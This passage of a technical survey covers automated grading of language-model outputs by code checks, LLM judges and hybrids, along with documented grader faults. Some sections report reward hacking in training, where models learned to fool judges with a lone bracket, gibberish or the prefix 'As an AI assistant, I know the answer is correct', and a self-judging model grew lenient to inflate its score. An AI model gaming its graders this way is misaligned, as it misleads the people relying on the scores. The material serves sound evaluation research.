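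ExecJudges needs new programs for every query, which makes the saving less certain. On the five DL collections, writing the programs without human grades cost 17 to 18 cents per query, while having Sonnet grade the test passages cost 5 to 9 cents. Agichtein and colleagues estimate that programs become cheaper than Sonnet at around 200 to 350 documents per query. They also found that a strong model has to write the programs. When the open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote them instead of Opus, agreement on the 2021 collection fell from 0.653 to 0.344.

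The speed advantage is more certain. PAJAMA compared 439 pairs per second on a desktop processor. OLMo-2 13B, a judge of similar accuracy, compared 9 per second on a graphics card, and GPT-5 Thinking took about 10 seconds per pair. Rules are also easier to change, because a developer can edit the code and regrade everything in minutes.

### Gaming a known program

Once people or models know which features a program rewards, they can produce those features without improving the quality of the output. Schools and testing companies had this problem long before language models. Essay-scoring software also relies on numerical proxies for good writing, and *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* describes a tool built to exploit them. The tool's incoherent essays got high scores from several scoring programs because they were full of the features those programs measure. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018),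 researchers at the testing company ETS, responded with a filter that flags such essays, but they admit that developers will almost certainly not think of everything.

The risk is greater when a program's score is the reward for training a model, since training favours anything that raises the score. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) gives the example of a request to describe a company in under 50 words, using "innovation" at least three times. One response says that the company values "innovation, innovation, innovation above everything" while its products break and its customers leave. This response passes checks on word count and keyword count, but no company would publish it.

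Neither ExecRubrics nor ExecJudges has been tested for gaming, though both papers describe it as a risk. For example, a search engine's developer who read the Salvation Army program could add "founded in 1865" to every page. Huang and colleagues didn't test gaming either, because they used PAJAMA's verdicts to train models to judge responses, not to write ones that would score well. Those models scored about four points higher on the original version of RewardBench than models trained on GPT-4's labels.

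Keeping the code secret would help less against a model in training than against people, because the model can discover what scores well by trial and error. Replacing the code with a judge doesn't remove the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a model on medical questions with a rubric and a strong judge. Judges preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's responses on 78.4% when they didn't.

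## Tests of checkers that use code for some criteria and a model for others

A mixed checker uses code for some criteria and a judge for the rest. The film service could count words with code and ask a judge about sensitive attributes. When there are thousands of prompts, a language model usually assigns each criterion to code or to the judge.

### IFEval's code-only instructions

IFEval, a 2023 test of instruction following, avoids the choice between code and a model by including only criteria that code can verify. According to *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), it has 541 prompts built from 25 types of instruction, such as length limits, required keywords and punctuation rules. One prompt asks for an email of at least 500 words that includes "correlated" and "experiencing".

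Grading by code is exact, but it leaves out everything about the response that the code doesn't test. Dash and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for two science fiction books with their authors and a response that ends with "Happy Reading!" Code can check for two list items and the closing phrase, but it doesn't check whether the books are science fiction.

IFEval reports a strict and a loose score. The strict score uses the response as written, so an opening line such as "Sure, here is your email:" can break a rule about how the text begins. For the loose score, the program also checks versions without the first line, the last line or the asterisks that mark bold text, and accepts the response if any version passes. This prevents some false failures but also accepts some responses that break the rule. For example, a 104-word film note with a five-word last line passes a 100-word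 limit, because removing that line leaves 99 words.

Loose and strict scoring on IFEval can lead to opposite conclusions. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained using Skywork, a model that gives each response a single score. After training, the share of IFEval prompts on which the model followed every instruction rose from 75.0% to 75.8% under loose scoring but fell from 72.5% to 68.0% under strict scoring. Perhaps training made the model add more introductions or bold text, which loose scoring is designed to tolerate.

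### AGENTIF's three classes

Real prompts contain many criteria that IFEval would have excluded. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) collected 707 instructions for 50 applications in which a model works as an agent, often with tools such as web search. The instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 criteria. GPT-4o sorted the criteria into three classes and wrote a check for each criterion, and people reviewed the results.

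| Class | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Simple logic can check the response directly | A required keyword |
| Code after extraction | The criterion concerns one part of the response, which a model has to find first | An abstract of at least 100 words |
| Judge | The criterion depends on meaning or taste | Language that a child can understand |

"The summary section has at most three sentences" belongs in the middle class. GPT-4o first writes an extraction instruction, which tells a model to copy the summary word for word, or to return `None` if there isn't one. For each response, the model then extracts the summary and passes it to code, which could look like this:

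```python
import re

def short_summary(summary):
    if summary is None:
        return False
    return len(re.findall(r"[.!?](\s|$)", summary)) <= 3
```

Models are often bad at counting, and code is bad at finding a summary that might be headed "In short" or have no heading at all, so the model extracts the summary and the code counts its sentences. Either step can fail. If the model copies only the first paragraph of a long summary, the count will be too low. If the summary mentions "Dr. Smith", the count will be too high, because the code treats the period after "Dr" as the end of a sentence. The developer also has to decide how to treat `None`, which means that no summary was found. Here a missing summary fails the check, but it should pass if the summary is optional.

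Some criteria apply only under a condition, such as "if the output exceeds 100 words, include the keyword 'paper'". Qi and colleagues split each of these into a yes/no question about the condition and a separate criterion. They leave the criterion out of the score when the answer is no, so a wrong "no" can hide a failure.

GPT-4o followed 87.0% of the instructions in IFEval but only 58.5% of the criteria in AGENTIF. AGENTIF's longer prompts probably explain much of the drop. But GPT-4o also did the extraction and judging for AGENTIF, so the 58.5% figure includes some grading errors that can't occur with IFEval's code checks.

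### A neuro-symbolic verifier

In January 2026, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, automated the whole process. Their system, NSVIF, takes any prompt and output and works in four steps:

1. **Extract.** A model lists the criteria in the prompt and writes a logical formula that connects them.
2. **Sort.** It labels each criterion "logic" or "semantic".
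3. **Check.** It writes a Python program for each logic criterion and a judge prompt for each semantic one. If a program crashes, the model gets three attempts to repair it by default, and then a judge takes over.
4. **Combine.** Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, determines whether the results satisfy the formula.

The formula can express more than the "and" rule. For example, it could require a film note to name either the genre or the director. It could also require a spoiler warning only if the note reveals the plot.

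Su and colleagues tested NSVIF on 820 outputs, of which 391 followed their instructions and 429 didn't. These are the results with GPT-4.1, with coverage and false failure rates calculated from the reported error counts:

| Checker | Coverage | False failure rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, whole instruction at once | 19% | 0.5% | 57.4% |
| Judge with an optimized step-by-step prompt | 90% | 44% | 73.8% |
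| Judge playing three roles that debate | 73% | 15% | 78.4% |
| Judge on each criterion, combined by formula | 81% | 13% | 84.1% |
| NSVIF, with code for logic criteria | 95% | 5% | 95.0% |

The simple judge passed almost everything. Many of the bad outputs had the right tone and topic but missed a required word count, and GPT-4.1 tended to estimate lengths instead of counting. Checking criteria separately and combining them by formula accounts for 26.7 points of the 37.6-point gap between the simple judge and NSVIF, and using code accounts for the other 10.9.

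The test also suits code unusually well. Eight of its ten types of criterion are logic criteria, and the other two are tone and topic, which the researchers chose because they are the least subjective. NSVIF also improves less on a better judge. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, reached 79.6% alone and 86.0% as part of NSVIF.

In 24 of NSVIF's 41 errors with GPT-4.1, the model changed the output while passing it to the checker, usually into a version that met the criteria. NSVIF could avoid this by having ordinary code pass the text to the checker. AGENTIF's extraction step carries the same risk. Another 12 of NSVIF's errors were wrong verdicts on semantic criteria.

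GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, had trouble mainly with classifying criteria. It identified every criterion in 734 of the 820 instructions but misclassified at least one in 508. For example, it treated topics as logic criteria and wrote code that searched for the word "education". With this model, NSVIF wrongly failed about 75% of the good outputs, compared with 4% for the simple judge. NSVIF was still slightly more accurate (60.4% versus 54.1%) because the judge detected only about 16% of the bad outputs.

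Separate checks also give more useful feedback. The researchers had GPT-4.1 retry nine instructions it had failed to follow. When NSVIF's feedback explained which criterion the output had missed, the model succeeded on all nine in fewer than five attempts. When told only that the output had failed, it still failed on three of them after 15 attempts and needed 11 for a fourth. Nine cases are very few, but the result is plausible, because a model told only that its output is wrong may change the wrong thing.

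### VerIF with code, a judge, or both

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) sorts criteria by a fixed rule. Code checks the "hard" criteria, which are those about length, format and keywords. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, judges all the others, which are labelled "soft".

They first compared checkers on picking which of two responses followed the instruction better. In some pairs the worse response broke only hard criteria, and in others only soft ones.

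| Checker | Hard criteria broken | Soft criteria broken | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| QwQ-32B only | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B only | 19.7% | 45.3% | 28.6% |
| Code and QwQ-32B | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Many of these figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, presumably because ties count as mistakes. Code that checks only length and keywords usually gives the same result for two responses that differ in style. The figures are therefore better for comparing checkers than for estimating how often a checker would be wrong in use.

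Peng and colleagues then used each checker to train Tülu 3 SFT, an open model, on 22,000 instructions. They tested the resulting models on IFEval (strict), on the third turn of the multilingual conversations in Multi-IF, and on CFBench, which covers a wide range of criteria.

| Checker used in training | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
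| Code for hard criteria, soft ones ignored | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |
| Judge for soft criteria, hard ones ignored | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
| Judge for all criteria | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| Code for hard criteria, judge for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
| The same, with Qwen2.5-72B as judge | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71 |

Training with code checks alone made the model worse on CFBench. About 78% of the criteria in the training data were soft, so the code did not check most of what the instructions asked for. The researchers conclude that removing either part of the checker degrades performance, but on CFBench the model trained with only the judge for soft criteria scored one point higher than the model trained with both parts. That difference is too small to mean much.

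Code checks made less difference in training than in comparing pairs. Adding them to QwQ-32B raised the share of correct choices by about 21 points, but a model trained with the judge alone scored within 3 points of one trained with both on every test.

The choice of judge mattered more. Replacing QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B, which is larger but doesn't reason at length, lowered the IFEval score by 7.6 points, even though IFEval contains only criteria that code can verify. This may be because the judge's verdict counts for half of each score, so a poor judge's errors can mask the results of the code checks. The judge must also decide in a single call whether a response meets all its soft criteria, which is harder than judging them one at a time.

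However, QwQ-32B needed eight graphics cards and about three minutes to grade each batch of 512 responses, and this grading took up roughly 80% of the training time. The researchers therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 130,000 of QwQ-32B's verdicts. This smaller judge needed one card and two minutes per batch, but the model trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval, compared with 84.5 for the model trained with QwQ-32B.

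### Averages and products

VerIF gives a response 1 point for passing all the code checks and 1 point for passing the judge, then averages the two. A film note that has the right length and keywords but mentions the user's ethnicity would pass the code checks, fail the judge, and score 0.5, which seems too high.

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cowork-Gym*, multiply the two scores instead. They generated about 65,000 practice tasks in which an agent works on files with a simulated user. Code checks the files and any fixed rules, and a judge assesses whether the content is correct and complete. With a code score s, a judge score c, and weights a and b that add up to 1:

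- reward = sᵃ × cᵇ

If both weights are 0.5, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a reward of 0.3, while their ordinary average is 0.5. The film note would get zero. Multiplication suits requirements that must all be met, but one broken code check can reduce the reward for good work to zero.

Zou and colleagues reduce this risk by testing each checker before they use it. The checker has to accept a correct completion of the task and reject incomplete, malformed and untouched versions. These tests need no human grades and should catch a check that passes or fails everything. They can't show whether the checker would catch a fault that none of the prepared versions contains. The researchers call for larger human audits to measure how often the checkers accept bad work or reject good work.

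### A program averaged with 25 judge scores

*Checklists*, which derives its checklists from the ways responses could fail, combines code and a judge within a single criterion. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores every item 25 times on a scale from 0 to 100, and the system takes the mean. If an item also has a program, which gives 100 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the item's score is the average of the program's result and the judge's mean. The total for the response weights each item by its importance.

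A model writes the program. Its prompt tells it to write code only if it is completely sure that a simple function can verify the requirement exactly, and otherwise to leave the item to a "human collaborator" described as reliable and cheap. The prompt calls deferring to this collaborator the safest choice 95% of the time. In fact no human is involved, and the judge handles those items alone. In one of the prompt's examples, the model writes code to test whether a text contains any Arabic, because Arabic letters have their own range of character codes. In another, it declines to write code to test whether a history course includes two mid-term exams and a final, because there are many ways to describe them.

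These instructions don't always work. One user asked for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" The checklist asked whether the text was in Spanish and whether the translation was accurate and complete. One response was correct, while the other mixed Spanish words with fragments of several other languages. The code gave both responses 100, while the judge gave the correct one 95.2 and the other 0.

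If only the first item had a program, the gibberish would score (100 + 0)/2 = 50 on that item and 0 on the other, for a total of 25. The correct translation would score about 96. Averaging therefore limited the effect of a bad program. The checklist seems to have helped too, because the same judge gave both responses 100 without it.

Averaging the program's score with the judge's makes the result less accurate when the program is right and the judge is wrong. Suppose a film note must stay under 100 words but has 104. The judge miscounts and gives it 80, the program gives it 0, and the item gets 40. VerIF would check this criterion with code alone. Averaging is a sensible compromise if nobody has checked the programs, but it adds the judge's errors to criteria that code can verify perfectly.

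The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with both kinds of check and with each one alone. These are the shares of FollowBench responses that met every constraint:

| Training | Format | Style | Situation | Content | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 87.3% | 78.1% | 60.0% | 71.4% |
| Judge only | 68.7% | 91.3% | 80.0% | 55.2% | 73.8% |
| Programs only | 62.7% | 90.7% | 81.8% | 59.2% | 73.6% |
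| Both | 64.0% | 90.7% | 80.0% | 66.4% | 75.3% |

Using programs and the model together gave the best average score. Adding programs raised the content score by 11 points, although they should matter least for content, such as an instruction to consider inflation when discussing interest rates. It lowered the format score, where programs should help most. Some of this pattern may be chance. The content scores are all multiples of 0.8%, which suggests a set of about 125 responses, so the 11 points amount to about 14 responses.

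The result also didn't hold for the base version of the model, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions. On FollowBench, training with both kinds of check raised its average from 38.8% to 51.7%, but training without programs raised it to 55.3%. On Arena-Hard, the version trained without programs won 23.1% of comparisons, while the one trained with both won 19.4%, about the same as before training. So the evidence that programs improve training is mixed, at least when they count as much as the judge.

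With 25 scores per item, grading the responses to 130,000 instructions took about four days on eight high-end graphics cards. Using five scores cut the time by more than half. The trained model still did about as well on IFEval and InFoBench, but its gains on FollowBench were less consistent.

### What training tests can show

A missing criterion that makes little difference when grading a fixed set of outputs can become a serious problem when a model is trained to meet the criteria. For example, the early *Checklists* experiments produced high-level overviews, which can touch on every item in a checklist without being the email or story the user wanted.

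The researchers then added a handwritten item to every checklist and gave it the maximum weight of 100. The item breaks their rule that each item should cover one requirement, and only a judge could apply it. They found the gap by looking at the trained model's outputs, and had apparently missed it when looking at the checklists.

A good result after training is harder to interpret because it depends on the training method as well as the criteria. For example, *Checklists* normally trained on the 40% of response pairs that differed most on at least one item. Performance fell sharply when it kept only 10%, although the checklists and the judge were the same.

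A checker can be worse at picking the response people prefer and still train a model that does better on some tests. On RewardBench's difficult chat pairs, Skywork picked the preferred response 89.9% of the time, compared with 80.7% for the checklists. But training with the checklists raised the model's FollowBench average by about 4 points, while training with Skywork lowered it by about 2. Skywork gave the better result on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness.

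Dash and colleagues separate these influences by keeping the training method fixed while changing the criteria and the judge. All their prompts contain constraints of the types used in IFEval, so they could also train a model with exact code checks for comparison. Their starting model, Command R7B, scored 73.9% on IFEval. After 200 training steps, the scores were:

| Source of criteria | Judge: GPT-OSS-20B | Judge: GPT-OSS-120B |
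|---|---|---|
| Written by the starting model | 75.1% | 81.0% |
| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| The true constraints | 85.9% | 86.6% |

Exact code with the true constraints reached 87.2%. Using a judge instead of code lowered the score by only 0.6 to 1.3 points, even though code is ideal for these criteria. Using DeepSeek-R1's criteria instead of the true ones lowered it by another 2.6 to 3.5 points. For training on this kind of task, getting the criteria right seems to matter more than checking them with code.

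Using a judge did surprisingly little harm, given how many mistakes GPT-OSS-20B made. In a separate test on the starting model's responses, it missed about 28% of broken constraints and wrongly failed about 13% of those that were met. Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of training examples, but not when a service uses a single verdict to decide whether to show a note to a user.

The training method can also ruin a result when the criteria are sound. When Dash and colleagues had the model judge its own responses during training, without safeguards, it could raise its training score by becoming more lenient. Its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. They fixed this without changing the checklists, by also training the model to judge labelled examples correctly and penalizing it for approving items in responses that had failed. After 100 steps, the best version scored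 77.0%.

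## Documented failures of code checks and of judges

Testing a checker on thousands of outputs measures its average accuracy but rarely shows why it made a particular mistake. To find out, someone has to read the outputs it got wrong. Several teams have done this, often because a score looked suspiciously low, and published their findings.

### An answer with too few decimals

In CORE-Bench, an AI agent gets the code and data behind a scientific paper and has to run the code and answer questions about the results. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% at first. Anthropic reports that one of its researchers then found several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". After repairs, the score was 95%.

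*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that switching to a different scaffold, the software that lets the model use files and run commands, raised Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench from 42% to 78%. The benchmark's maintainers then raised it to 95% by correcting the grades on eight tasks and deleting a ninth, whose data had vanished from the web. The grading repairs therefore account for about 17 of the 53 points gained. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard still lists 77.78% as the automatic score, with 95.5% after manual validation.

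The maintainers had tried to allow for rounding. They ran each task three times by hand and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the result of a further run 95% of the time. With three runs, the standard interval is the mean ± 4.97 × the standard deviation. If all three runs give exactly 96.124991, the standard deviation is zero, so the interval has no width and any rounded answer fails.

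The usual repair is to normalise answers before comparing them, for example by allowing a small relative difference:

```python
from math import isclose

isclose(96.12, 96.124991, rel_tol=0.001)   # True
isclose(96.20, 96.124991, rel_tol=0.001)   # True
```

The first answer is right and the second is wrong, but both pass. Rounding the expected value to as many decimals as the answer has would reject 96.20 but also accept "96". Someone has to decide how much precision each question needs, which takes more time than adding the tolerance.

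Other agents have failed despite following their instructions. According to Anthropic, some Terminal-Bench tasks asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests checked only one location. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, had tasks that asked for a certain score, but the grader required a higher one, so models that ignored the stated goal did better.

Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for every task and confirming that it passes. This takes as long as solving the task once. It would have exposed the METR fault if the solution had stopped exactly at the stated score. It wouldn't have exposed the rounding fault, because the full number, 96.124991, passes. The maintainers would have needed to test a second correct answer in a different form to find that fault.

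### Equivalent answers in mathematics

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how often rule-based checkers reject correct answers in mathematics. They took 1,000 questions from each of four training datasets and had GPT-4o label models' answers as right or wrong. Its labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 1,000. The team then ran three widely used rule-based checkers on answers from a strong open model.

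More than 99% of the answers that passed the rules were correct, but the rules rejected 14% of correct answers on average and 22% on Skywork-OR1, a harder collection. They rejected over 40% on general science questions. Some rejected answers need only a little context to recognise as correct, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours", or 0.5π for 90° in a geometry problem.

The rules also did worse on stronger models' answers. Huang and colleagues think this is because only strong models solve the hardest problems, whose answers are complicated and can take many forms. A developer who switches to a better model could therefore see more false failures even though the check hasn't changed.

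Programmers can add rules for units and angles, but they can't write a rule for every case. Huang and colleagues tested an alternative that runs the rules first and sends only the rejected answers to a judge. This raised the share of correct answers that passed by about 3 percentage points and kept precision, the share of passes that were correct, above 98%. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3 on six mathematics tests when trained with this combination and 55.0 when trained with rules alone, though training took 25.7% longer with the combination.

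### Judges that accept a bracket

Adding a judge gives a model in training something new to exploit. Huang and colleagues trained a small judge to verify answers, and it recognised more of the correct answers that the rules had rejected (62%, up from 49%). When they used it to train another model, the training scores rose sharply after about 450 steps, but GPT-4o's grades for that model later fell steeply. The judge often accepted a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, and the model had learned to produce them. The best test result from this run was 55.6, barely better than with the rules.

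The researchers then tried such tricks on many judges, using 471 problems. The last column gives the results for prefixes such as "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct".

| Judge | Lone symbol accepted | Gibberish accepted | Reassuring prefix accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their trained judge, 1.5B | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% |
| The same model before training | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7% | 9.8% | 30.2% |
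| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9% | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Larger judges are harder to fool, but the large mathematics model still accepted a response consisting of a single symbol nearly one time in five. The untrained 1.5B judge was also easy to fool, but the model trained with it never learned to fool it. A training run without visible cheating is therefore poor evidence that a judge is robust.

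The most resistant judge, xVerify, gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a trick more chances to mislead the judge. They trained a model with xVerify-3B and saw no cheating. However, developers get no explanation of its verdicts. A code check that rejects answers without a letter or digit takes almost no compute, but it blocks only one of these tricks. All these judges are from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's best models.

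### Tests that demand too much or too little

SWE-bench Verified is a collection of 500 repairs to open-source software. A model's repair passes if it passes a set of hidden tests. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

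- The tests for 49 tasks were too narrow, meaning that they required one particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name missing from the task description. A correct repair with a different function name failed immediately.
- The tests for 26 tasks were too wide, meaning that they covered things the description left out. One description mentioned a single bug in a function, but the tests covered three.
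- The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

The auditors chose tasks that a model had failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole collection. They found faults in 82 of the 500 tasks, so the rate for the collection is at least 16%. This is still high for a collection that experts had already cleaned. In 2024, three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to pick these 500.

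Faulty tests can also reward the wrong ability. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled a parameter from the software's release history. The tests required that parameter, but the task never explicitly mentioned it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the collection. Finding the faults had taken several large rounds of human review.

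Other tests on the same collection were too weak. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) cites SWE-ABS, a project that wrote plausible but wrong repairs and added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected about 20% of the previously passing repairs from the top 30 submissions, and all 30 submissions changed rank.

Code checks can wrongly pass some programs and wrongly fail others, and these errors can cancel out. *CodeAssay* (2026) audited 135 programming tasks, fixed the descriptions and tests, and regraded 1,890 programs. This changed 170 grades (9.0%), 83 from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. The total number of passes rose by only four, so the average score would not have revealed the errors.

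Language models can do some of this auditing more cheaply, but their reported success can be overstated. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* cites Task Verification Bench, which tests automated auditors on faults that benchmark maintainers have acknowledged. In its results, counting every flagged task as a success overstates by up to 54 percentage points the share of these faults that auditors find, presumably because auditors often flag a task for some other reason.

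### Tests written by models

False failures can be much more common when models write the tests. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write tests for short programming problems and ran them on solutions already known to be right or wrong. Only 19% to 42% of the correct solutions passed the model-written sets of tests. The models were good at choosing inputs that would expose a mistake but bad at working out the correct output for each input, so their tests enforced requirements that were not in the problem.

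The same models did well when the rule was short and explicit. When asked for code to test whether a word "contains a double letter", they were almost always right. A word limit is this kind of rule, unlike "handles unusual input sensibly". Most of the models were open models from 2024 and 2025 that answered without reasoning first. Among newer models, reasoning first helped Claude Opus write better tests but didn't help GPT-5.1.

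One repair Chen and colleagues tried was to discard any set of tests that rejects a solution known to be correct. This cut the false failure rate from between 58% and 92% to at most 5%, but only 5% to 39% of the sets remained. For the weakest model, 43% of the remaining sets passed the correct solution without testing anything useful. Detecting those sets requires a known bad solution.

The other repair runs a correct solution on the chosen inputs and replaces the model's expected outputs with that solution's outputs. This gave 3.3 to 10.6 times as many usable test sets, which still caught 94% of wrong solutions. The repair requires a correct program, which a film service doesn't have for its notes, but the service can still keep a few approved and rejected notes and run every new check on them. For example, SPADE generated a check for chatbots that searched for "unrelated", and testing it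 on one answer about football would have exposed the flaw.

Reading the check is a weaker safeguard, especially against omissions. Models reviewing lists of acceptable answers detected wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. If people show the same pattern, a developer reading a list of genre synonyms will probably question "SF" but not notice that "space opera" is missing.

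### Verdicts predicted from the criterion

A judge is supposed to base its verdict on the response. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do this. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judge responses from four small models on about 43,000 HealthBench criteria, then trained PubMedBERT, a small language model for medical text, to predict the verdicts from the criteria alone.

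Its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the responses. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of "met" verdicts predicted correctly and the share of "unmet" verdicts predicted correctly, so always guessing the same verdict scores 0.5. Predictions were also better than chance on ResearchRubrics, a collection of criteria for research reports.

This alone doesn't show that the judge ignored the responses. Small models nearly always fail some criteria, such as giving the exact dose of a drug, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable. So Bagaria and colleagues ran two more tests.

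In one test, Mistral-7B wrote two responses for each criterion, one meant to meet it and one meant to break it. The judge evaluated each response separately. A good judge would get both right, while a judge guessing at random would land in each row of this table 25% of the time.

| Verdicts on the two responses | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 186 | 37.7% |
| "Met" for both | 107 | 21.7% |
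| "Unmet" for both | 112 | 22.7% |
| Both wrong | 88 | 17.8% |

The judge kept the same verdict in 44.4% of pairs. (The paper's text gives 39.6%, which doesn't match its own counts.) About 60% of the individual verdicts were right. The researchers inspected the pairs, but some of the errors may still come from Mistral-7B, an old model that could easily have written a response that didn't do what it was meant to.

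In the other test, the response stayed the same and Mistral-7B reversed the criterion. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's responses and 32.2% for Llama's. For Gemma's responses, it returned "unmet" both times in 82.4% of cases. One of the two verdicts must be wrong if the criteria are exact opposites, but a response that doesn't mention doctors meets neither "advises seeing a doctor" nor "advises against seeing a doctor". This makes the result harder to interpret than the first.

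A developer can run the first test on any judge by writing a few pairs of outputs that differ on one criterion. The test takes two calls per pair, plus the time to write the outputs, and will quickly expose a judge as weak as this one.

### Errors on single criteria

Stronger judges do much better. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* compared the judgments of 18 models with human labels on 2,458 pairs of an output and a criterion. The best balanced accuracy was 94.7% on research reports (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and 89.4% on records of coding agents at work (GPT-5.4). Individual human annotators scored 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, so the best judges were about as accurate as people.

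If errors are independent, 94.7% accuracy on each criterion still means that about 42% of outputs graded on ten criteria get at least one wrong verdict. The researchers had also removed the roughly 6% of criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify. Developers' own lists probably contain more of those.

Judges made two main kinds of error. They sometimes accepted an output that met only part of a criterion, and they sometimes added a requirement that the criterion didn't contain. In an example of the first error, the criterion forbids quoting or paraphrasing the hidden instructions. An assistant refuses to reveal a secret key but explains that a hidden rule forbids it. The judge passes this because the key stayed secret, even though the explanation paraphrases the hidden instructions.

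The natural fix for partial acceptance is to split compound criteria. For example, "Names the genre and the shared cast" becomes two criteria, so a judge can't pass a note that names only the genre. Splitting requires an extra call and adds another chance of a false failure. It is unclear how much splitting helps, because the researchers removed compound criteria before the test.

There is better evidence for judging criteria separately and asking for reasons. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared these choices on criteria from instruction-following tests. GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 63.4% when it judged a whole checklist at once without giving reasons, 70.4% when it gave reasons, 75.5% when it judged one criterion per call, and 82.2% when it did both. Doing both requires more calls and longer replies. In long coding records, putting four or five criteria in one call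 often lowered judges' performance by more than ten points.

Asking the judge to quote its evidence, as *Autorubric*'s prompt does, lets code search the output for the quotation and catch an invented one with very little compute. A genuine quotation may still not support the verdict, and there is nothing to quote when the fault is an omission.

GPT-4o scored only 56% on the difficult half of *RubricEval*, which consists of criteria on which four judges had kept disagreeing. Two other models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, supplied the labels for this half. In a sample from the whole collection, people agreed with 85% of the labels, so some of GPT-4o's apparent mistakes are probably errors in the labels.

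### A new wording or a new judge

Small changes to the judge's instructions can change its verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges each compared pairs of answers to ten questions under two prompts with the same meaning. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 11% to 47%. One of the prompts also added step-by-step instructions, so the changes may not be due to wording alone.

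When rewording a prompt changes a judge's verdicts, part of the change is ordinary inconsistency between runs. *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of 880 items with two wordings each, stresses that researchers need to separate this inconsistency from the effect of the wording. A developer can do this by also running the original wording twice.

No wording suits every judge. In the test with agents' coding records, telling the judge to require that a criterion be met explicitly and completely raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Clarifying the criterion doesn't necessarily help either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that when a model clarified rubrics without seeing human labels, judges agreed more with each other but no more with people.

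Irrelevant text in the prompt can make a judge less accurate. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, had language-model judges choose the better of two pieces of code. When they added a distracting cue to the prompt, the accuracy of a GPT-based judge on test-writing tasks fell from 77.5% to 62.5%, although the code hadn't changed. To counter the effect of the order in which the two pieces appear, they recommend repeating each comparison with the order swapped, which doubles the number of calls.

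Changing the judge can shift scores even more. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the judges graded the whole checklist at once without giving reasons, 80% of responses met the requirements according to GPT-4o, but only 55% did according to GPT-5.1. Grading one criterion at a time with reasons narrowed the range to 62–74%.

Judges with similar accuracy make different mistakes. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, the mistakes of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview overlapped by an average of only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. GPT-5.4 was stricter than the other two on coding records, often treating optional steps as required. A developer who replaces one judge with another may therefore see similar accuracy but different outputs failing.

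Before using a new judge, developers can check it against saved human grades. This takes few model calls, but it requires grades that still reflect what they want. Developers can also grade the new outputs on which the old and new judges disagree. This is efficient because at least one judge must be wrong about each of them, but it misses errors that both judges make.

### Which failures people notice

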